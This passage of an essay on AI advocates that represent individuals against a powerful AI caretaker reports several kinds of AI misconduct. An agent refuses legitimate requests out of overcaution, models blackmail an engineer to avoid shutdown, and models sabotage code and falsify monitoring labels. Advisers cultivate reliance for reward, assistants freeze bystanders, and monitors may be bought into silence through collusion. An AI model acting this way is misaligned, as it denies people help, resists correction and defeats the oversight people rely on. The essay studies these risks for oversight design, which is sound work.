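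In all seven failures, the agent refused a legitimate request. It would not estimate the market value of a 2018 Honda Civic, saying it could only carry out transactions with specific sellers, and it gave a similar reason for not recommending a restaurant. The agent applied the user's limits on purchases to everything it did. Greenwood blames a prompt full of cautious language about duties, which led the model to refuse when in doubt, and recommends adding examples of tasks the agent should carry out.

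For Ruth, this kind of failure could be as bad as betrayal. Her move is already scheduled. If her advocate declines to question the forecast because the advocate has authority over housing but not medicine, she will be moved on the same day as if it had been working for the caretaker.

GPT-4o mini is far behind current models, so the failure rate is weak evidence about them. The scenarios are also single exchanges in which nobody pressures the agent, whereas Ruth might rely on her advocate for years.

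### When advice builds reliance

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a long relationship between a person and an AI that can only give advice. Write ε for the share of her behaviour that follows the advice. The rest of the time, she does what she would have done anyway. After each round, her reliance becomes

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Suppose Ruth starts at zero, δ is 0.05 and η is 0.1. Her reliance is 10 per cent after one round and 54 per cent after ten, and it levels off at two thirds. She never decides to hand over two thirds of her choices. She just checks the advice less often because it is usually good.

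Oberman then asks what an adviser would do if it earned a reward for her approval in each round. Building reliance gives up some reward early for more later, so it is worthwhile only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, the adviser's best policy builds reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen. A developer who tested it only in shorter sessions would find nothing wrong. Inspecting each piece of advice might not help either, because a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person was already going to do.

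Capping the adviser's influence from outside the relationship limits how much control the person it advises can lose. Wiping its memory often enough removes its incentive to make the person rely on it. Neither measure restores control already lost, and wiping the memory would make an advocate much less useful. Gwern's guardian angel, for example, is useful only because it accumulates years of knowledge about one person.

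Oberman leaves the question of how a person's wishes change to future work, so the model does not show that advice changes them. Even if it doesn't, a person's reliance on advice could distort the advocate's report of their wishes. Suppose the advocate learns Ruth's preferences from her choices, and two thirds of those choices follow its own suggestions. Most of its evidence about her then reflects its own advice. It might tell the caretaker, without meaning to mislead, that Ruth now enjoys quiet evenings alone, after suggesting most of those evenings itself. The advocate could reduce this risk by recording what she wanted before it advised her and giving those records more weight than her later behaviour.

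### Wishes a person cannot form

Ruth at least knows what she wants to say. A caretaker far more capable than people might offer them choices they have no concepts for. Conitzer explores this by analogy in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, which imagines the memoirs of humans whom ants have somehow made to act on the ants' interests, as the ants understand them. In one version, humans do only the tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters, and don't know what to do when a disease wipes out the colonies. In another, they find killing anteaters so satisfying that they set up anteater farms. In a third, humans may only give advice, so they can tell the ants where food is but can't explain infection.

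The memoir closest to an advocate's work describes a council that decides what the ants would want if they understood everything humans do. After much controversy, it concludes that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand relativity would no longer be much like an ant. The council might give up on the question and maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but it would be acting on its own view of what is good for them. An advocate that acts on extrapolated wishes, as ELYSIUM's would, faces the same difficulty.

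Ruth's advocate could avoid guessing by treating any option she can't understand as one she has not accepted. Conitzer illustrates the harm this could do in another of the memoirs, where humans may take only actions that ants would recognise. The humans lead infected ants away from the nest but may not develop an antifungal treatment, and many colonies collapse. The harm would be smaller if the caretaker were only somewhat more capable than people, because with enough time and help people could learn to judge most of its proposals. Conitzer considers this possible but sees no reason to be confident of it.

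Conitzer also thinks a lot depends on whether moral realism is true, meaning that there are facts about right and wrong that do not depend on anyone's opinion. If there are, a superintelligent AI might discover them, and people could feel more comfortable leaving decisions to it. But those facts might not favour people. Conitzer raises the possibility that the right thing to do is to let humanity gradually die out and to fill the universe with a society of lizards. In that case, people would still need an advocate to argue for their interests.

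### What loyalty to one person costs others

Loyalty to one person can also endanger other people. Thomas Cederborg illustrates this in a reply to Roko by assuming that ELYSIUM works perfectly, so that every Advocate represents its person faithfully and nobody can break a rule. In his example, Bob doesn't want to hurt anyone, but he believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics, and Steve is a heretic. The rules forbid Bob's Advocate to torture anyone or to create a mind that doesn't enthusiastically consent to existing. It therefore designs OldSteve, a person Steve might have become in other circumstances. OldSteve consents because he believes he has a duty to exist, and he suffers terribly because of how his own mind works. Nobody has tortured him, but Steve regards OldSteve as a version of himself and would be horrified.

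A new rule could forbid this particular trick, but Cederborg argues that Bob's Advocate would be better at finding loopholes than people are at closing them, so Steve would remain in danger as long as a powerful AI wanted to hurt him. Roko replies that AI systems could help negotiate the rules, and that Bob's Advocate could operate without any knowledge that Steve exists. Roko also admits having no fully satisfactory answer to disputes over what people may demand of each other's worlds.

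Cederborg finds a similar gap in Roko's rule that anyone can stop a computation by giving up an equal amount of resources. Suppose ten people have 100 units each but need only 10 each. Together they can give up 900 units to destroy everything that nine other people own, and still have all they need.

Cederborg would rather let each person influence which wishes about her a powerful AI adopts. Steve could then keep Bob's Advocate from adopting the aim of punishing him. Roko expects this to cause even more conflict. This influence would also affect harmless wishes. For example, Ruth wants her friends to go on living downstairs. Because that wish is about them, someone would have to decide whether her advocate needs their permission to pursue it.

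People can lose out even when nobody wishes them harm. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulates an assistant that helps one user while a bystander shares the same space, a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each try to reach a goal square, and a new goal appears whenever one of them succeeds. The assistant receives rewards only for helping the user.

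Yang and colleagues measured the bystander's *empowerment*, meaning how much its own moves affect the state of the grid three steps later. If its moves lead with equal probability to four different states, its empowerment is 2 bits. If a badly placed box makes them all lead to the same state, its empowerment is zero. They counted the bystander as disempowered if this measure was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities, and trained the assistant either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it.

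| What the assistant can do | Layouts with a disempowered bystander: assistant increases the user's empowerment | Layouts with a disempowered bystander: assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Both the lowest and the highest rates occurred when the assistant could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that obscured the user's goal, and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's options, so it had less to gain from freezing the bystander. In some layouts, the bystander started out trapped behind a box, and the assistant harmed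 it by leaving it there, since freeing it would not have helped the user.

These figures show how often the bystander lost some control, not how much, and we can't use a tiny grid to predict how often this would happen in a city. They do show that an assistant's goal can matter more than its power. One remedy is to reward the assistant for both the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

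Ruth's advocate would face the same trade-off if the caretaker had promised her ground-floor flat to a man who uses a wheelchair. If Ruth won her case, he would have to keep waiting. An advocate that cares only about Ruth has no reason to mention him, and one that gives his needs equal weight might concede before the argument starts. In a human court, he would have his own lawyer. If only Ruth has an advocate, he could lose the flat because that advocate is loyal to her.

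### Can developers train loyalty in?

Developers would have to train AI models to have this loyalty, and they can't yet rely on training to give a model the values they intend. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the more encouraging evidence. An earlier Anthropic study had put AI models in fictional dilemmas, including one in which a model could blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down. Anthropic's shorter post on the research, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96 per cent of the time, and that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test.

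In experiments on older Claude models, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise users who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight. Although the dilemmas were the users' and not the AI's, the model's own misbehaviour in a fictional test fell to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers instead trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its test score improved but its results in separate audits did not. An advocate could likewise pass a loyalty test because its developer had trained it on similar questions.

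A perfect score on one test does not rule out misbehaviour elsewhere. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* describes leading models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels for monitoring AI. In separate work, Anthropic used automated researchers to repair such failures, but did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. An advocate that kept learning from Ruth for years would go through a lot of further training.

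None of these tests measures loyalty to a particular person. A model that would never blackmail anyone might still give up on Ruth's objection too easily because most of its training favours longer lives. Auditors could test for this by giving the advocate pairs of clients with equally strong cases, one who wants what the advocate would normally recommend and one who wants the opposite. If the advocate finds fewer flaws in the caretaker's forecast when working for the second client, it is not yet loyal enough to represent Ruth.

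## Independent judgement: separate developers and training lineages

Even a perfectly loyal advocate is little use to Ruth if it makes the same mistake as the caretaker. One obvious precaution is to get the advocate from a different developer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) note in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that people generally assume models from different providers make different mistakes. If the caretaker and the advocate are each wrong about one tenant in ten, and their errors are independent, both should be wrong about only one in a hundred.

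That calculation multiplies the two error rates, which is valid only if the errors are unrelated. If the caretaker and the advocate tend to be wrong about the same tenants, the advocate will miss many more of the caretaker's mistakes.

### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose each system errs at rate e. Score each system 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. The error correlation, r, is the covariance of the two scores divided by their variance. The covariance is the rate at which both err minus e², and the variance is e(1 − e). Rearranging gives

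rate at which both err = e² + r·e(1 − e).

If e is 0.1, the caretaker and the advocate both err 1 per cent of the time when r is 0, and 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.09 = 3.25 per cent of the time when r is 0.25. Dividing this joint error rate by e gives the share of the caretaker's mistakes that the advocate repeats. The advocate can catch the rest.

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Caretaker's mistakes that the advocate can catch |
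|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.77 | 7.9% | 21% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Here, catching a mistake only means disagreeing with it. If the question has a yes-or-no answer and the two systems are equally accurate, the advocate is wrong in half of their disagreements, so someone still has to work out which system is right each time.

Ruth might consult several advocates and average their estimates. If n estimates have equally large errors and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of one. The average of m independent estimates has 1/m times that variance, so n correlated estimates are worth

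m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. This number can never exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.25, ten advocates are worth about three independent ones, and a thousand are still worth slightly less than four.

Pairwise correlations also can't show how often a whole group fails together. Imagine three advocates that each get 10 questions wrong out of 100, with each pair sharing 3 of those mistakes. If every pair shares the same 3, all three advocates fail together on 3 questions. If each pair shares a different 3, at least one advocate is right on every question. The pairwise correlation is 0.22 in both cases. Chen (2026) proves the general point in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and concludes that no vote among models, and no method of choosing between their answers, can be right on a question they all get wrong.

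### How similar models' mistakes are

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, a public leaderboard with results for 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this rate was 60 per cent. Random guessing among the wrong options would produce 33 per cent. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so part of the excess would appear even between systems with nothing in common.

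Kim and colleagues also found that, on the second leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company (by 6.6 percentage points) or had the same base architecture (by 7.6 points), after allowing for other factors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even across companies and architectures. An advocate good enough to follow the caretaker's forecast may therefore be more likely to share its mistakes.

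Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure and also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance. For example, two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of yes-or-no questions. The measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

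They also had nine models judge whether other models' answers were correct. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked a smaller Qwen model as right 71 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67 per cent of the time, although Llama was more accurate. If the caretaker judges arguments in the same way, an advocate less similar to it might find more of its mistakes but have a harder time persuading it.

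The models in both studies are now old, as are the three compared in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026): GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro. But Spiro's task was closer to Ruth's dispute because it involved forecasting. The models estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from each estimate to get the model's error. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Three forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones (3/(1 + 2 × 0.77)).

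This correlation probably overstates how alike the models are. Two forecasters who give every event a 70 per cent chance will both be off by 0.3 when it happens and by 0.7 when it doesn't. Their errors are perfectly correlated, but this could be because nobody could have predicted the events better. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, which would be inflated in the same way, but they come from other research and may involve more predictable events. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of shared bias. Averaging their forecasts would leave most of that bias in place.

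*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of items, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent by majority vote. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed, so some of the panel's "errors" are defensible readings. Even so, the equivalent figure for the human annotators was 5.79 independent votes.

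Chen's study covers 67 newer models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These were among the leading models in June 2026, though their makers have since released better ones. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2.3 per cent. Seventeen is a small number, and an error in the answer key would look like a universal failure. But the pattern recurred in programming, where all the models failed on the same 7.9 per cent of tasks.

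Unlike the research above, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) directly tested whether it helps to choose a checker from another family of models. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, they had 15 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, judge whether claims were true. They used a simple classifier to read each model's verdicts from its internal activity. The average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9 per cent compared with 9.8 per cent for pairs from the same family. With a second type of classifier, it was slightly higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9 per cent compared with 8.4 per cent.

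The formula for two systems with different error rates, p₁ and p₂, helps explain why:

rate at which both err = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The correlation affects only the second term, and the first term was about as large in these tests. Suppose the caretaker and the advocate are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.36 between their errors. Both are then wrong together 4.2 per cent of the time. Replacing the advocate with an equally accurate one from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, reduces this to 3.3 per cent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving the advocate's error rate reduces it to 2.9 per cent.

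The shared error rate also ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent between individual pairs. Choosing an advocate by brand is therefore much less reliable than testing it against the caretaker. On average, a second model disagreed with only about 40 per cent of the more accurate model's mistakes.

Such tests normally need an answer key, and nobody has one for how long Ruth will live. Gorbett and colleagues partly get around this by giving both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both is certainly wrong about one of them. If both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the method proves that they share at least 6 errors. It can't detect the other 4, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. A caretaker and an advocate that consistently agree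 Ruth should move would therefore pass this test even if both were wrong.

### Questions that are hard for everyone

Two systems can have correlated errors without any common ancestor, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose each system gets 2 per cent of easy questions wrong and 42 per cent of hard ones, and that a fifth of all questions are hard. Each then has an overall error rate of 10 per cent. If neither system has any connection to the other, both will be wrong on

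0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42² = 3.6 per cent

of questions, rather than 1 per cent. That is equivalent to an error correlation of 0.28. These figures are invented, but they show that difficulty alone could produce a correlation as large as the one between model families.

Programmers encountered this problem long before language models. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether the versions would fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss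 it with one another. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random test cases.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on only about 126 tests, given the programs' individual failure rates. Differences between the two universities don't explain the clustering, because the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all occurred at both. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others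 and lead different people to make the same mistake.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entrance test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the shared failures occurred because the task required the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

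Voting still reduced failures. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed 131 times. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419. Voting eliminated mistakes that only one program in a group made, but not those that most of the group shared. A panel of advocates would similarly protect Ruth from one very poor advocate but not from a misconception that most of them hold.

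*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures this loss by dividing the reliability that voting adds by what it would add if failures were independent. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, summarises the results for twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved less than half the gain expected from independent failures. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions.

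Difficulty may not fully explain the panel's shortfall. Kohli sorted items by how much the human annotators disagreed about them and found that this disagreement accounted for only 7 to 14 per cent of the shortfall on the main dataset. A question that is easy for people can still be hard for every language model, but in that case the models probably have something in common that people don't.

### Shared data, ancestors and teachers

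Large language models all learn from much of the same public internet, which Spiro lists as one likely cause of the correlated forecasts. Another is that developers fine-tune their models to give answers people like, which may push different models towards the same habits. Spiro also compared the models' average errors across five subject areas with those human forecasters made before ChatGPT existed, and the two patterns were very similar (a correlation of 0.87). Five data points are far too few to settle this, but the result suggests that the models learned some of their biases from people. If so, two companies could train their models separately, and both models could still pick up from human writing the assumption that an old woman who refuses to leave home must be depressed.

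Systems that share a base model are much more closely connected. Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves without correcting what it has wrongly learned. This would limit the independence of the customised versions of leading models that Greenblatt wants many firms to offer, though they could still be more loyal.

Distillation can connect even models that share no weights. Filtering the teacher's known mistakes out of the training data may not be enough to prevent this, because Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that a teacher can pass on traits through data that appears unrelated to them, an effect they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except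 numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. In some cases, the student then answers "cat" much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Training one to imitate the other on any task then tends to bring their weights closer together, which can affect unrelated behaviour too. The researchers found no transfer between models that had started from different weights. On this account, an advocate with its own base model would be safe from subliminal learning, even if it trained on some of the caretaker's outputs.

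Later experiments give conflicting results on how robust the effect is and whether it needs a common starting point. Nief and colleagues found it fragile. It appeared when they trained a small set of additional weights but vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test, a student model chose wolves 50 per cent of the time with the same instructions as in training and 13 per cent of the time without them, compared with 9 per cent before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that none of three animal preferences transferred in either direction between OLMo and Qwen, two models from different families.

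Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between unrelated models. Contrary to Nief and colleagues, they also found transfer when they trained all of a model's weights. They tried many combinations of training settings and counted a run as a success if the student's preference was stronger than that of every comparison student whose teacher had no such preference. Transfer was rarer and much weaker between unrelated models. When teacher and student came from the same small Pythia base model, 97 per cent of runs succeeded, and the typical effect in successful runs was 35 percentage points. When they were Pythia models with different starting weights that had seen their training data in a different order, 19 per cent succeeded, with a typical effect of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, 14 per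 cent succeeded, with a typical effect of 2.5 points.

Tang and colleagues were looking for any transfer across many settings, so their results are compatible with another team finding none in one particular setup. Their most detailed experiments used very small models, and the strongest transfer between different models often required so much training that the student model became worse at language. A separate base model therefore seems to give substantial but incomplete protection. All three papers study harmless preferences, mostly for animals, so they don't show that a mistaken belief about old people's health would spread in the same way.

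Tang and colleagues also tested a method in which the student writes its own text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each next word. The method passed on a preference in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Developers increasingly use this kind of training, so an advocate could pick up a trait from another company's model without being trained on any text that model wrote.

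Customers may not know that such a connection exists. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, a model from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. That month, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee. These accusations come from competitors, but if they are true, an advocate from one country and a caretaker from another could have been trained on the same model's outputs without either developer telling the public.

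Outsiders can sometimes check whether one model descends from another. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed statistical tests for whether two models began training from independently chosen random weights. Rearranging the units inside a network, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. If two models have separate origins, shuffling the units of one therefore shouldn't make the two match any worse. A fine-tuned model largely keeps its ancestor's order, so the two match unusually well before shuffling. Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. They also designed a test that still works if someone rearranges a model's weights to disguise its origin.

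These tests require access to both models' weights, which a caretaker might refuse. They also detect only shared weights. If a developer trains an advocate from new random weights entirely on the caretaker's answers, the tests will correctly classify the two models' weights as independent, although the advocate may have learned many of the caretaker's mistakes.

### What would make a lineage separate

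Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems can share: data, model ancestry, training procedure, software tools, method of checking, and the standard they check against. Buying from a different vendor changes the training procedure and may change the ancestry, but often leaves the data much the same. For Ruth's advocate to have a separate lineage, its developer would need to start from new random weights and keep the outputs of the caretaker and related models out of every stage of training. The developer could not, for example, use those models to write practice problems or grade the advocate's answers. It would also have to remove AI-generated text from anything it collected online, or rely on text written before AI writing was common.

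The advocate would also need some evidence that the caretaker never had. It might learn from interviews with people who had moved in old age, including those who wished they hadn't, rather than from medical records that list a refusal as a symptom. People who had no part in training the caretaker would have to decide which of the advocate's answers to reward. The advocate would also need its own standard for Ruth's welfare. If it too measured her welfare in years of life, it could check every calculation in the forecast and find no errors.

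For some checks, the advocate shouldn't rely on its own judgement. Ordinary software can recalculate a survival table without relying on a language model's assumptions about old people. Ghanem recommends such tools wherever they apply, but they can only check whether something meets a stated requirement, not whether the requirement is the right one. Ghanem therefore wants people to keep authority over the requirement, which in Ruth's case means that someone other than the caretaker decides what counts as a good outcome for her.

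Even a separate training history would not prove that the advocate's judgement is independent, because the advocate and the caretaker could still fail on the same hard questions. Ghanem treats independence as something to measure for each pair of systems. An auditor could give the advocate a set of flawed forecasts, some containing mistakes the caretaker has made and others containing mistakes from unrelated sources. If the advocate misses 30 per cent of the caretaker's mistakes but only 10 per cent of the others, the ratio is 3, while independence would give a ratio of 1. The auditor would have to repeat the test whenever either system changed.

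Goel and colleagues point out that developers use models to label training data because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. A developer that refuses to learn from the strongest available models therefore has to pay people for much of what its competitors can get from a model. It will probably also end up with a weaker model, for reasons similar to those that keep open-weight models behind the leading models.

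To see what that weakness could cost, suppose the caretaker is wrong about 100 of 1,000 tenants. One possible advocate is a close relative of the caretaker, with the same error rate and an error correlation of 0.4. The alternative is an advocate with a separate lineage and a correlation of only 0.1, which is optimistic given how much hard questions alone can contribute. The formula for unequal error rates gives these results:

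| Advocate | Its own error rate | Caretaker's mistakes it catches | Mistaken objections it makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close relative of the caretaker | 10% | 54 | 54 |
| Separate lineage, somewhat weaker | 20% | 68 | 168 |
| Separate lineage, much weaker | 30% | 56 | 256 |

The somewhat weaker advocate helps 14 more tenants than the close relative, but only 29 per cent of its objections are right, compared with half of the relative's. The much weaker one catches hardly any more mistakes than the relative, and more than four in five of its objections are wrong. A caretaker that receives so many bad objections might reasonably stop reading them carefully, and a good one that it misses could be Ruth's.

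Her advocate could ask a stronger system to review its objections before it sends them. But if that system is related to the caretaker, it will tend to reject the objections that only an independent advocate would raise. It would be safer to filter out the objections that ordinary software or a reliable record can show to be wrong, and send the rest.

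## Independent interests: would the advocate side with the caretaker?

An advocate that finds a flaw in the caretaker's forecast may keep quiet about it if it benefits from doing so. Economists call this collusion, a private deal between the watcher and the watched at the expense of the person the watcher works for. This is a different problem from two related systems missing the same flaw, which can happen even when neither has anything to gain.

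### What it costs to buy silence

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analyses such deals in a model that adds a supervisor to the usual principal and agent. Economists usually cite the version published in 1986. The supervisor sees some of the agent's work that the principal can't, and reports on it. The agent might be a factory worker who makes parts, and the supervisor an engineer who tests a sample and tells the owner how many are faulty. If the worker and the engineer can't make private deals, the owner can get honest reports cheaply by paying the engineer the same salary whatever the report says, which removes any reason to lie. The owner then pays the worker less when the sample contains more faulty parts.

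This arrangement fails if the worker can secretly reward the engineer. The worker loses money if the report is bad, and the engineer loses nothing by writing a good one, so both gain if the worker rewards the engineer for undercounting. The owner in this example has no other evidence of quality and would do better not to hire the engineer. Tirole also cites a 1963 book by the sociologist Michel Crozier, who had studied a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly. Managers there found it very hard to get information from foremen, who mostly sided with their workers.

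Ruth is the principal in her own case, and her advocate is the supervisor. The caretaker is the agent, although it is by far the most powerful of the three.

Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, worked out what it takes to keep a supervisor honest. Their supervisor is a public agency that regulates a monopoly and reports to Congress. If the agency reports that the firm can produce cheaply, Congress stops overpaying the firm, and the firm loses an amount L. The firm would spend up to L to prevent the report, but favours are worth less to the agency than they cost the firm. An official would rather have money than expensive dinners, for example, and an outright bribe could get both sides prosecuted. If a favour worth 1 to the agency costs the firm 1 + λ, the agency gets a fraction k = 1/(1 + λ) of what the firm spends. The agency can therefore receive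 at most kL, and the firm can buy its silence unless reporting brings the agency more than that.

Suppose the caretaker would lose 40 units from a report on Ruth's forecast, because it would have to reopen a housing plan that depends on her flat. If the caretaker loses 2 units by granting a favour worth 1 to the advocate, then k is 0.5 and the threshold is 20. An advocate that gains 15 by reporting would prefer a favour worth 18, and the caretaker would lose 36 by granting it instead of 40 from the report. An advocate that gains 25 by reporting would need a favour that loses the caretaker more than 50, so no deal is possible.

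Such favours don't have to be money. Laffont and Tirole mention future jobs with the firm, friendly relations, and the firm refraining from criticising the agency publicly. A caretaker might offer extra computing time, or faster answers to the advocate's questions about its other clients.

The caretaker has a reason to offer them only if it would lose something because of the report. If it really wants accurate forecasts, it will welcome the correction. If it is indifferent to Ruth and nobody can make it act, it can ignore the report without losing anything. The danger is in the cases between these two. For example, the caretaker may be a group of systems, and the one that plans moves may lose resources whenever the others discover a mistake and reverse its decision. That planner would have 40 units to protect even if the other systems meant well.

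The planner could also pay the advocate not to look in the first place. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this kind of deal to Tirole's model. In a simple version, a search costs the advocate c and has probability p of finding the flaw, and reporting the flaw brings the advocate R. Searching is then worth pR − c to the advocate on average. The search would cost the caretaker pL on average, so it can offer a favour worth up to kpL to prevent it. The advocate will search only if pR − c is greater than kpL, which means

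R > kL + c/p.

If c is 1 and p is 0.1, the threshold rises from 20 to 30. An advocate that gains 25 by reporting would never hide a flaw it had found, but the caretaker could still pay it not to search. Bac and Kucuksenel show that the principal can ignore this danger if c/p is small, meaning that monitoring is cheap and likely to produce information.

Several parties may want Ruth's advocate to stay silent. The man waiting for her flat might have an advocate too, which could offer in return to drop an objection against another client of Ruth's advocate. If that favour is worth 5, reporting has to bring her advocate more than 25. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the pressures from a polluting firm and from its neighbours also add up instead of cancelling out. The firm gains when Congress doesn't learn that the firm's costs are low. When costs are high, the neighbours gain if Congress doesn't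 find out, because it orders less production when it is unsure. Congress must therefore pay for honest reports whether costs are low or high. Customers who want more production have no such influence, since hiding information never helps them. Ruth's friends are in the same position because they want the truth to come out.

Congress can reduce the danger by lowering L. Laffont and Tirole find that Congress should accept some waste and give the firm weaker incentives to cut costs, because the firm then gains less from secrecy. If the caretaker's planner lost only 10 units when someone reopened a case, the threshold for Ruth's advocate would fall from 20 to 5. People would have to design the caretaker this way while they still had the power.

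Another remedy is to keep relationships short. Tirole argues that hidden deals are easier to sustain between parties who deal with each other for years, and suggests this is one reason organisations hire outside consultants and governments move civil servants between posts. Ruth's advocate might face the same caretaker for decades. Replacing the advocate every year would end any hidden deal between them, but it would also lose the long acquaintance with one person that makes Gwern's guardian angel useful. The old advocate could pass its records to the new one, if someone checked whether it had left anything out.

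### Loyalty that nobody pays for

In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress can counter the firm's favours by paying the agency more than kL for an unwelcome report. Ruth can't reward her advocate this way, because her allowance comes from the caretaker and she has nothing else that an AI system needs. Her advocate's honesty must therefore depend on its own values or on a reward from someone else, perhaps another AI system.

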